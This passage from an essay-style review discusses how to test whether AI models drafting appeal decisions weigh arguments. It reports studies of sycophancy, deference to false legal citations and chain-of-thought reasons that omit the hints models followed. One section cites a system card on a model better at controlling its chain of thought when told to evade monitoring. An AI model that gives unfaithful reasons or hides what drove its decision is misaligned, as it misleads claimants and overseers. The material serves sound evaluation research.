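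The remedy is to rewrite the letter so that it reads as though he had never made the argument. It helps to have two people do this separately and to test both versions. As a control, the reviewer should also run the original file with only something irrelevant deleted, such as the sentence giving Garrity's telephone number. If deleting the telephone number lowers the win rate by 10 points, a similar fall after removing an argument is not evidence that the argument mattered. To check whether length matters, the reviewer can replace the argument with neutral text of the same length.

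It is easier to forget to edit the other side's papers. Suppose the agency replied that a postmark shows when a sorting office handled a letter, not when someone posted it. If the reviewer deletes argument C from Garrity's letter but leaves this reply, the model's input still shows that he relied on the postmark, but only through the agency's account. The test may then show a small effect because the argument is still there, or a large one because the model receives the rebuttal without Garrity's own case.

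There are four versions to run here: with the argument and the agency's reply, with neither, with only the argument, and with only the reply. Comparing the first two shows how much the whole exchange helped Garrity. If it made almost no difference but the argument alone has a large effect, the model probably accepted his point but found the reply convincing. Without the last two versions, this would look the same as a model that had ignored him. No deletion can distinguish an argument the model ignored from one it considered and rejected on its merits, like his unsupported claim about the wages.

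### What counts as one argument

Everything so far assumes that the reviewer has divided the submission into arguments correctly. The same model and the same runs can give different scores depending on that division. If the printed date and the postmark count as two arguments, each has a leave-one-out score of 1 point. If they count as two pieces of evidence for a single argument, that the notice was late, that argument has a score of 40 points.

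Researchers also disagree on which unit to use. ContextCite mostly works with sentences. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prefer single tokens in *TokenShapley*, because one sentence can contain several facts. In their example, a model recommends a medicine, and the user wants separate evidence for its effect on migraines and its danger to the liver. Smaller units give more detail but depend more on one another. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried single words, their formula predicted the effect of removals less well.

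For a legal test, the law should determine the unit. The two dates belong together because both bear on the one-year limit on notice. A lawyer would see this at once, while an algorithm would have to try combinations to discover it. But the choice of unit can be abused. An agency could split a claimant's case so finely that no piece seemed to matter, show that the court would expect no piece to be influential, and then say that none deserved an answer. A claimant who wanted to show neglect could split it the same way. Two people should therefore divide the submission independently before anyone runs the model, and the report should give results for each legal issue and each point within it.

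### What it costs

The four versions of Garrity's file require 800 runs. At an assumed 10 cents each, they would cost $80, which seems reasonable in a dispute over $4,200. Testing every appeal this way would make the system 800 times as expensive to run, so an agency would probably test a sample of appeals and any that a claimant challenged.

The number of runs needed rises quickly with the number of arguments. In an appeal with 40 arguments, testing each one takes 41 versions, and testing every pair takes another 780. ContextCite saves runs by fitting its formula to a few dozen random versions. But *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out that ContextCite has to fit a new formula for each example, so the runs done for one appeal do not reduce the number needed for the next.

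Liu and colleagues reduce the computation within each run. Versions that begin with the same text can share part of the calculation. The software can test whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. It can also use a smaller model from the same family instead of the large one. Together, these shortcuts made the calculation more than 300 times faster, and its scores were closer to the true leave-one-out scores than those of earlier methods.

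Sharing calculations is harmless apart from small rounding differences, but the other two shortcuts need care in an appeal. Testing paragraphs first relies on the finding that a paragraph's score was nearly equal to the sum of its sentences' scores, with a correlation of 0.97 on a set of encyclopedia questions. Garrity's dates don't fit that pattern, because their separate scores add up to 2 points and their joint score is 40. Testing the group first is still the right approach, provided it contains both dates. The smaller models' scores had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.94 with the large model's, which is good enough for choosing which removals to test but isn't evidence of how the large model treated Garrity's postmark.

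A mathematical result from November 2026 suggests that the length of the file need not matter. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, avoid deleting passages one by one. They reduce the weight that the model's attention gives to many passages at once, in random combinations, and measure how the output begins to change. From these measurements they calculate what deleting each passage would do. To estimate every leave-one-out score to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, the number of calls to the model grows in proportion to

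$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

This expression does not depend on context length. The paper also proves that no method with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor.

The proof assumes stability, which roughly means that complicated interactions among passages fade quickly enough to ignore. Their one experiment was consistent with this, but it used a small model and 12 short passages, and they call their experiments "extremely minimal". The method also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which an agency that rents a model may not have and a claimant almost certainly will not. Because the method is a faster way to calculate leave-one-out scores, it would still give each of Garrity's dates a score of one point.

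### What lawyers make of the extracted passages

Lawyers may not recognise as reasons the passages that software finds when it searches a whole file for the text that mattered. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They used two methods to extract the passages behind its predictions. One, MaRC, learns which parts of the text it can blank out without changing the prediction. The other, ISR, tries several ways of scoring the text and keeps the passages that affect the prediction most.

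A legal expert judged whether the passages from ten cases supported finding a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish one. ISR's passages failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed both in seven. Many of the passages were fragments, such as "stated that, based" or part of a date. Another expert had chosen passages from the same cases, usually whole paragraphs, and these were sufficient far more often, even though they contained fewer words in total than MaRC's.

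Yet MaRC had done well on the automatic tests, which work much like removal tests. The first measures how well the prediction holds when the classifier sees only the extracted passages, and the second measures how much it weakens without them. MaRC scored 0.61 on the first and 0.78 on the second, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random passages. So the fragments probably affected the classifier's predictions, and the expert was right that they were not legal reasons. ISR's results are harder to interpret because its passages scored only 0.28 on the first test, barely better than random ones. ISR may have picked the wrong text.

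The study covered only ten cases, and only one expert judged the passages. The classifier was much simpler than the models that now draft decisions, and it produced only a prediction. Some of the fragments result from the two methods, which tend to produce short extracts and can cut a sentence in half. A current language model given the same cases might depend on quite different passages.

A reviewer who deletes whole arguments avoids fragments that make no sense as reasons, because a person has chosen what to delete. But that reviewer will never discover that the outcome depended on something nobody had listed, such as a form number or the name of a local office. An automatic search of the complete file could find such a detail, and that fragment would then be the most important result of the test.

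## Changing an argument's strength, wording and place

Strengthening Garrity's claim about the wages can show whether the model ignored it or rejected it for lack of proof. If the model rejected it only because he had no pay record, he should win more often once he attaches one. If nothing he writes about wages affects the decision, the record will not help. Deleting the claim cannot distinguish these two cases, because it would not change his chances in either.

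The reviewer also needs to change how the argument is presented without changing its content, because an argument can influence a decision just by being long, polished or last in the file.

### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, built a test like this for Chinese criminal law. Some of their edits ought to change the decision, such as making a deliberate act negligent, moving a sum of money across a legal threshold, or adding facts that amount to self-defence. Others ought not to, such as changing the defendant's wealth, rewording the facts, or adding an irrelevant expert opinion. They score a model with two averages, one for each group of edits:

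$$\text{Invariance}=\mathbb{E}\,[\mathbb{1}\{f(\tau(x))=f(x)\}]\quad\text{(irrelevant edits)}$$

$$\text{Alignment}=\mathbb{E}\,[\mathbb{1}\{f(\tau(x))\neq f(x)\}]\quad\text{(relevant edits)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's decision in case $x$, $\tau(x)$ is the edited case, and the square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false. A system that gave the same answer to everything would have perfect invariance and no alignment, so neither number is very informative alone. Chen and colleagues found that existing models often changed their decisions after irrelevant edits and failed to distinguish similar offences.

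Alignment counts any change, even one to the wrong answer, so they also check whether the model chose the right statute. Sampling noise is a bigger problem. Two runs of Garrity's unedited file agree only 58 per cent of the time, so a harmless edit would score about 0.58 on invariance even if wording had no effect. For a single appeal, it is better to run each version many times and compare the win rates.

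Here are invented results for Garrity, with 1,000 runs of each version and the rest of the file unchanged.

| Version of argument A (the wages) | Should he win more often? | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| As he sent it, with no pay record | | 70% |
| With a pay record showing that he worked only one of the two weeks | Yes | 95% |
| With a pay record from a month not in dispute | No | 71% |
| Same facts in different plain words | No | 70% |
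| Same facts, written much more eloquently | No | 78% |

Attaching the relevant pay record raises Garrity's win rate by 25 percentage points. The wage argument he sent could have won, but it failed because it lacked proof. The conscientious official also treated it as an unproven argument. The record from the wrong month is a control, because without it a model that responded to any official-looking attachment would pass the test. The win rate can rise by 25 points only because this model gives the late notice too little weight. If a model gave the notice its full weight, Garrity would already win nearly every time, and the reviewer would have to remove the dates before testing the wage argument.

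The eloquent version raises his win rate by 8 percentage points, although it contains nothing that would help an official decide whether the agency counted a week twice. Out of 1,000 claimants with the same case, about 80 more would win if they could write well or pay someone who could. A model like this one would justify the concern in *Goldberg* about claimants who cannot write effectively.

Clearer writing should sometimes help a claimant. If Garrity's own letter were so muddled that nobody could tell which week he meant, a better version would add information. For this reason, two people should independently list the facts in each version before the test, and the table includes a rewording in plain words. The model may also be inferring something from the style, for example that an eloquent claimant has a lawyer who checked the figures. That guess might be reasonable, but a claimant's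 prose is not evidence about the agency's wage entries.

The eloquence effect is also easy to miss because it is smaller than the 9-point margin of error for 200 runs of each version. With 1,000 runs of each, the margin is about 4 points, and the whole table costs $500 at 10 cents a run. That is a lot to spend on one appeal over $4,200, but very little for an agency that wants to know how its system treats people who write badly.

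### When the better advocate wins

A pay record plainly strengthens Garrity's argument, but the split appeals that Suttle and Lillis studied have no agreed answer. They used 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates, and each wrote 300 short arguments covering both sides of every case.

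They then tested 20 set-ups as judges, using large and small models with different amounts of reasoning before the answer. In each of about 24,000 trials, a judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, and had to name the winner. Different advocates always wrote the two arguments. Since each advocate argued for either side at random, it should win about half its trials if the judge is indifferent to who wrote what. For two advocates with $m_1$ and $m_2$ wins in $n$ trials against each other, the judge's persuadability is

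$$p_2=\frac{|m_1-m_2|}{2n}$$

If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other wins 25, the score is the difference in wins divided by twice the number of trials, which is 50/200, or 0.25. The score ranges from 0, when the advocates do equally well, to 0.5, when one of them always wins. The overall score is the sum of the differences $|m_1-m_2|$ for all six pairs of advocates, divided by twice the total number of trials.

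All 20 set-ups were persuadable to some extent. Overall scores ran from 0.08 to 0.20, which means the stronger advocate won between 58 and 70 per cent of the time. In each judge's most unequal pairing, the stronger advocate's win rate was between 63 and just over 90 per cent. For the large proprietary models, it was between 66 and 79 per cent.

Suttle and Lillis tested whether chance could explain the scores and found that every judge scored higher than it would. Chance still makes the lowest scores look more impressive than they are. The formula counts the size of the difference regardless of which advocate is ahead, so random variation raises the score. With about 100 trials for each pair, a judge that decided by tossing a coin would score about 0.04.

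A good barrister presumably improves a client's chances before a human judge too. Suttle and Lillis did not run the same trials with human judges, so their figures cannot show whether the models are easier or harder to sway than human judges. Suttle and Lillis also decline to say how persuadable a judge should be.

### Steady judgment and guesswork can get the same score

A judge may have low persuadability for two very different reasons. It may have formed its own view of the case, which a clever argument rarely changes, or it may be unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one, so that the two sides' arguments cancel out and chance or position decides the result. Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests that help distinguish these explanations. In one, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they asked the judge to decide without any arguments, then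 gave it only an argument for the side it had decided against. The table shows five of their judges. The overall results come from trials in which the advocates had seen only the facts and the legal question.

| Judge | Stronger advocate won | Reversed order changed the result | One-sided argument changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 18% | 11% |
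| DeepSeek chat | 69% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 62% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano had the lowest persuadability score of the five models, but that score is weak evidence of independent judgment. Reversing the order changed its result more than half the time, roughly as often as random choice would, and it gave way to most one-sided arguments. GPT-5.1 had a similar persuadability score but was much steadier in the other tests, so its low score probably does reflect a settled view of each case.

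A tribunal that bought a model for its low persuadability score could therefore end up with the worst judge available. Testing models on the paired changes from Garrity's appeal as well would prevent this, because a model that cannot evaluate arguments should also fail to respond to the pay record.

### The order of the arguments

Reversing the order of the two parties' arguments, which should not affect the decision, changed between 11 and 58 per cent of results, depending on the judge. Seven of the 20 judges significantly favoured one position, two of them the first party and five the second. Others showed no overall preference, but their individual results still changed with the order, favouring the first party in some cases and the second in others.

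Sampling noise would have changed some of these results anyway. As a comparison, Suttle and Lillis report how often each judge gave its most common answer when the file contained no arguments. For Gemini 3.1 Pro with more reasoning, this was 92 per cent. It is tempting to conclude that chance accounts for only 8 per cent of changes, but a reversal test compares two answers, and either could be the unusual one. If the 92 per cent applied equally to every case, two runs of an unchanged file would disagree about 15 per cent of the time:

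$$2\times 0.92\times 0.08\approx 0.15$$

Gemini's results changed in 11 per cent of the reversals, which noise alone might explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5's changed in 18 per cent, but noise could account for at most 6 of those percentage points, because with more reasoning the model gave its usual answer 97 per cent of the time. Adding arguments may also make a case closer and the answers noisier, so a cleaner test would run each full prompt twice in the same order and twice in opposite orders.

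An agency can remedy this at little expense by running every appeal in both orders and sending it to a person when the results disagree. This would stop Garrity from losing because his letter came before the agency's reply, though it would not make the model better at weighing arguments.

Suttle and Lillis used version 3.1 for these follow-up tests because Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro. A claimant who challenges a decision several months later could easily find that the model that made it is no longer available.

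### Agreeing with an objection, or with a citation

A second version of the one-sided tests used the same case and argument, but showed the model its own earlier decision first and then gave the argument as the user's reply. If the model tended to stick to what it had already written, it should change its answer less often in this version. GPT-5.1 did change its answer less often. With low reasoning, it did so 19 per cent of the time without the earlier decision in view and 6 per cent with it.

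The four Claude set-ups moved sharply in the opposite direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with more reasoning, rose from 11 to 55 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, rose from 29 to 88 per cent. The argument had not changed, so its merit cannot explain the shift. Suttle and Lillis attribute it to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person addressing it, which developers can encourage when they train models to be helpful.

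Ordinary disputes give some protection against a model simply agreeing with the person addressing it, because the two parties disagree with each other. The risk is greater when only one person responds to a draft. Suppose an official tests the draft on Garrity's appeal by objecting to it, and the tool promptly reverses its conclusion. She may think she has found an error when she has only shown that the tool yields to objections. To tell the difference, a reviewer can reply to the draft many times with the pay record, and equally often with "I think this is wrong" and no reason. Only the pay record should change the result.

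Models may also defer to a text that looks authoritative. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws repeal, extend or complete one another. They gave models the relevant documents, then subtly altered those documents, for instance by changing the date a law took effect. The instructions allowed the models to discount material that seemed misleading, but the models still tended to follow false legal sources over what they had learned in training. This tendency was stronger in larger models.

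A difference in tasks may explain why that last finding seems to conflict with Suttle and Lillis, whose larger judges mostly resisted one-sided arguments better. A model can disagree with an argument, whereas a statute in the file looks like the law it has been told to apply. Molfetta and colleagues note that models that follow instructions better can be worse at resisting false authority. Their questions did not involve two parties in dispute, so their results are only indirect evidence about a case like Garrity's.

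A tester could turn their idea into a direct test by adding a sentence to the agency's reply that falsely says a recent amendment extended the one-year limit to two years, and leaving the real rule in the file. Garrity should still win on the dates. If his win rate falls sharply, the agency can defeat his best argument with a false citation. A human official might be fooled too, but she could look up the amendment, so the test should give the system whatever search tools it normally has.

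### Better points or better prose

Strong advocates may win because they raise better legal points, which hearings are meant to reward, or because they write more persuasively. Suttle and Lillis looked for evidence of both. For half of the arguments, they gave the advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. If judges respond to legal content, this should narrow the gap between weak and strong advocates. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but none of the decreases was statistically significant.

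They then made an advocate argue against itself, giving only one side the summary. The side with the summary won more often in all eight pairings, so content does seem to matter. But the effect was small, as that side's win rates ranged from 51 to 68 per cent and only the highest was significant by itself.

Judges were also more persuadable on American cases than on Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. Suttle and Lillis treat this as further evidence that the judges respond to an argument's content, since models have more knowledge of American law and should be better at recognising a good point about it. The inference is weak because there were only five cases per country, and the Irish appeals may have been more one-sided.

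The number of arguments affected some judges' decisions, but in opposite directions. When one advocate made more points than the other, all four set-ups of Alibaba's Qwen3 favoured the longer list, by as much as 59 per cent to 41. Gemini 3 Pro favoured the shorter list by a similar amount. A claimant has no way of knowing whether the agency's model favours longer or shorter lists. One can test for this by adding a plainly worthless fifth argument to Garrity's letter and seeing whether his win rate changes.

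It would help to know whether the judges preferred the arguments that lawyers think are better. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments, both for the same side of the same case, and choose the one more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 pairs, when chance alone would have given about 90. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

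where $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which they agreed and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Theirs was 0.116.

Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the AI judges did. But neither rated GPT-4o the worst, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The judges may have been responding to something that lawyers don't value, but this is uncertain because the graduates barely agreed with each other.

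The models in the main trials date from late 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The largest models did best in the one-sided tests, which is some reason to expect newer models to do better. The two-sided trials give less reason to expect this, because neither size nor extra reasoning reliably made models harder to persuade. An agency choosing a model today should repeat these trials on that model.

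### Models that follow the law every time

Two experiments by the legal scholar Eric Posner and his co-author Shivam Saran make paired changes to cases with a clearer answer. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The legal question was whether someone who helps an army can be convicted only if they aimed that help specifically at its crimes. Each version of the file contained either a precedent that supported the conviction or one that supported reversing it. The defendant either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or publicly ridiculed the court.

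The result should have depended on the precedent and not on the defendant's character. GPT-4o followed that pattern, but the human judges were influenced by the defendant's character, and the precedent had no significant effect on them. When the precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while the judges upheld it about 40 per cent of the time.

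OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4o, but *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeats the exercise with GPT-5 and a more ordinary dispute. A woman is severely injured in a car crash while her friend is driving. Her damages are $750,000 under Nebraska law, but Kansas law caps them at $250,000. A court in Wyoming must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment treats as the state where both people live. The experiment varies the court, the place of the accident and which party seems more sympathetic.

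Moving the case to a different court changes the rule but not the facts, which is the test proposed earlier for Garrity's rent. GPT-5 gave the answer the designers considered correct in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges had done so 52 per cent of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the sympathetic party. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, but some older models did much worse.

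GPT-4.1 was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming, because it always applied the law of the state where the two people lived. The facts influenced its answers, but the rule for choosing which facts to use had no effect. This pattern matters more than its total score of 50 per cent, which guessing could also produce.

The judges' 52 per cent also needs careful interpretation. They had 50 minutes and no clerks, so some probably just made mistakes. But they avoided the cap more often than the law required, and Posner and Saran suspect that many thought it unjust to cut an injured woman's damages by two-thirds. South Dakota's test may also have allowed this, because courts applying it consider where the injury occurred as well as where the parties lived. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all in Kansas, and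 thought the parties' shared home state was trivial by comparison. Posner and Saran are not sure this choice was wrong.

If they are right to hesitate, GPT-5's perfect score in South Dakota partly measures agreement with the people who designed the test. Its record in Wyoming is easier to interpret because the rule there leaves little room for disagreement.

### Whether strict rule-following shuts out some arguments

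A judge who always applies the rule won't be swayed by eloquence or sympathy, but may not be swayed by a good argument for an exception either. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced legal rules against justice in each case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference.

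This gives whoever writes the instructions great power over the parties. A model told to apply the rules will give little weight to Garrity's argument about his rent, which is correct under his scheme. A model told to reach a just result might also give little weight to the one-year limit on notice, a technical rule that lets him keep money he may owe. One sentence in the instructions, which Garrity never sees, could therefore determine which of his arguments have any chance. A reviewer who obtains the instructions should test the file with different versions of that sentence.

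Posner thinks the models' strictness makes them worse judges. Law students in the war crimes experiment had also followed precedent more closely than the judges did. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he asked in an April 2026 lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most people would not, but that doesn't show that strictness makes a judge worse. Students lack experience in much of what judging requires, such as assessing witnesses and running a trial, but they could still be better than judges at ignoring a defendant's charm.

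Another problem with treating the judges' flexibility as a form of listening is that none of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, as Posner and Saran report in *Judge AI*. If a defendant's remorse affected the result but no judge acknowledged it, the prosecution had no chance to argue that it should not count. A hearing is supposed to let each side answer what may decide the case, and a decision-maker who bends the rules for undisclosed reasons denies the other side that chance, even when the result is kinder.

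Strictness is a failure to consider an argument only if the law makes that argument relevant. Garrity's scheme rules out hardship, but Hallam's rule refers to "good cause", and nobody can list every good cause in advance. If a model accepted a hospital stay only because hospital stays are the standard example, it might reject an equally good reason that was rare in its training data, such as a landslide that closed the only road. English law has long forbidden officials to apply a policy so rigidly that they refuse to listen to anyone with something new to say.

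One can test for this by replacing Hallam's hospital stay with other reasons for missing the review, such as a landslide, a late bus or forgetfulness. Her chances should fall gradually as the excuse gets weaker, and an unusual excuse should work as well as a familiar one of equal merit. If she often wins with a few standard excuses and almost never with any others, the model is matching her reason to a list.

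One proposed remedy for irrelevant influences has the same problem. Chen and colleagues also built a system, LexGuard, that translates criminal statutes into formal logical conditions. One model extracts facts for the prosecution and another for the defence, and a program then checks which conditions those facts satisfy. In their experiments, irrelevant changes affected decisions less, because facts that match no condition drop out before the final check. But an argument would also drop out if the people and models who formalised the law had not foreseen it. This hardly matters for Garrity's dates, since a program can compare 3 March with 17 March, but Hallam's argument would be lost if the formalised conditions did not cover landslides.

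## Testing whether the written reasons report what decided the case

Garrity cannot rerun his appeal repeatedly. He has a written decision, and a court reviewing his case would usually have little more. Courts often infer from an official's reasons whether the official considered the arguments. This assumes that the reasons have some connection to how the official reached the result. Researchers can test that assumption with a language model.

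A model's reasons are faithful to the extent that they report what produced its answer, and plausible to the extent that they convince a reader. A model can easily give plausible reasons that are not faithful. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's models defended opposite results in the same case with analyses that a legal expert could not fault. Suttle and Lillis's judges often reversed their verdicts when the parties swapped places, and they could presumably have defended both verdicts just as well.

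The chain of thought and the published decision are also two separate texts to test. The decision is meant for a reader and may leave out most of the chain of thought or give grounds that never appeared in it.

### Planting a cue

In one test, a researcher asks a model a question, then asks it again with an irrelevant hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasons would mention it.

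Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that the cues they used, such as an answer credited to an authority figure, shifted models' answers but never appeared in the explanations. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length before answering. The hints that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had followed appeared in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time. For DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 39 per cent.

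Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints. For five of the hints, which were written in words, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. The disclosure rate is

$$\frac{\text{switches in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

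It was 69.7 per cent overall, and ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably disclose more. The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

| What the hint told the model | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
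| The question's hidden data list this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The two hints that models least often disclosed resemble material that belongs in an appeal file. The file contains the agency's original decision, which the same model may have drafted, and often an opinion from someone senior.

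These percentages depend heavily on the method used to judge the chains. Young's main figures come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether each chain relied on the hint. A second method, which began by searching for key phrases, gave 82.6 per cent overall and 97.3 per cent for the professor's opinion. Many chains evidently mentioned the professor without presenting the opinion as a reason for the answer. Young also got 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double Chen's figure, and suggests that blunter hints, a possibly updated model and a more lenient judge explain the difference.

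*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports the last suggestion. It reports that an older judge model scored DeepSeek-R1 close to Chen's figure, while a newer one found much more disclosure in the same transcripts. The post covers thirty models, up to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series. Anthropic had written that its recent models hardly used such hints, which would leave the test with nothing to measure. The post found that they still use them, though less often than older models. GPT-5 disclosed hints fairly often, but the GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the hints they followed, and followed wrong hints more often than most of the other models.

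All thirty models disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. This may be partly because a model pointed to the right answer can then work it out properly, so the hint is not the whole reason for its answer. But a gap of 19 points remained after the researchers dropped every question that a model sometimes got right unaided. Improper influences may therefore be hardest to find in a decision when they favour the correct result.

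For the newest commercial models, the researchers could read only the developer's summary of the chain, which may have omitted some disclosures. Other evidence also suggests that chains are becoming less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what the chain contains. OpenAI based this largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, an instruction a tribunal would not give.

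The published answer is usually worse evidence than the chain. Young counted key words in each and found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of chains but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. Young calls this suppression, but the prompt only told the models to select one answer and didn't ask for an explanation. A tribunal would ask for reasons and might get more acknowledgement. Even so, an agency that publishes the decision but deletes the chain is probably deleting the better evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) likewise says that monitoring chains for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

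A reviewer could plant a cue in Garrity's file, such as a note in the header saying that the agency's lawyers expect the appeal to fail. Suppose the note reduces his wins from 700 in 1,000 runs to 400, so that dismissals rise from 300 to 600. The note must then account for at least about 300 of the dismissals, though sampling noise makes it impossible to tell which ones. If only 60 of the 600 dismissals mention the note, then at most about 20 per cent of those it caused (60 in 300) mention it.

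### Reasons that change while the verdict stays the same

A cue can also alter the explanation without altering the result. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small language models judge written summaries. Most tests compared two paraphrases of the same summary, so the two differed little in quality. The researchers added labels supposedly showing whether a language model or an older program had written each one. They then swapped the labels or used an impressive but meaningless badge.

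Even when the judge gave the same verdict with and without labels, its explanation changed by an average of between 0.75 and 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical texts) to 1 (maximally different texts). Those values are suspiciously high for two explanations of the same verdict, and may partly reflect how the software compares texts. A change of wording is also harmless if the grounds stay the same. More worryingly, a sizeable share of the explanations from two of the models used language that fitted the label, although the label had not changed the verdict.

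The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they told the judges to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before choosing. This made the judges easier to fool with padding. When the researchers added redundant text to one summary, 48 to 70 per cent of the explanations echoed the cue, compared with 30 to 55 per cent without the instruction. This may be because a list of criteria gives the model more ways to praise a long text.

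The other remedy worked better. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations, and could not change them afterwards. It then scored the summaries using only the notes, and the scores determined the winner. The share of explanations that echoed the padding fell to between 15 and 26 per cent. In another test, the judges saw false labels, gave a verdict and then learned the true labels. They changed 76 to 85 per cent of their verdicts without the locked notes and 5 to 22 per cent with them.

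The experiment tested only summaries and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Still, an agency could copy the procedure at little cost. The model would write a note on each of Garrity's four arguments, quoting his letter, before any part of the process named a winner. That would make it harder for the model to invent reasons for a result it had already reached, although something irrelevant could still influence the notes.

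### Changing the chain of thought

Planting a cue shows whether the written reasons leave something out. Researchers test whether the reasoning affects the answer by editing the chain of reasoning and letting the model continue from there. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains short, inserted mistakes and reworded the text. According to Young, they found that the effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

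In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first step in the reasoning of an agent based on GPT-4o. The answer stayed essentially the same for 96 per cent of science questions and 92 per cent of general-knowledge questions, but for only 20 per cent of mathematical ones. In one run, the agent had to start from the premise that humans are not warming the climate, and it still reached its usual conclusion. The paper describes a set of 500 questions but bases its overall rate on 30 audited chains of reasoning. The percentages are therefore rough, though the contrast between mathematics and the other subjects is large enough to take seriously.

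Some steps in a chain also matter more than others. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step at a time, deleted everything after it, and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer weakened:

$$\text{drop}=\frac{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|}\times 100$$

Here $LD$ is the gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the best wrong one, adjusted so that models are comparable. A drop of 100 means the model no longer prefers the correct answer, and a negative drop means it preferred the correct answer more strongly after the corruption.

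The effect peaked 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the chain, and later steps added little or even hurt. One model, Gemma-2-9B, answered 99 per cent of a set of logic puzzles correctly with a drop of −52.5, so its chain was interfering with answers it could reach without one. The study used only three small, fairly old models and 100 items per task, and deleting the later steps makes any one step's effect hard to isolate. But if the pattern holds for decisions, a sentence rejecting Garrity's argument near the end of a long chain may come after the outcome is settled.

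The largest of these experiments replaces the start of the model's reasoning with someone else's. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, had OpenAI's o3 write a subtly flawed argument for a wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems. They placed it at the start of the model's thinking, as if the model had written it, and let 12 open models carry on. They used only cases in which the inserted argument contradicted the model's own view. An output counts as faithful when

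$$\chi(o)=1,\qquad \chi(o')=1,\qquad \kappa(o,o')=1$$

where $o$ is the original output and $o'$ is the one after the insertion. The value $\chi$ is 1 if the reasoning, explanation and answer all support the same conclusion, or if the text identifies what was wrong with an earlier step when it changes course. The value $\kappa$ is 1 if the insertion changed the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer.

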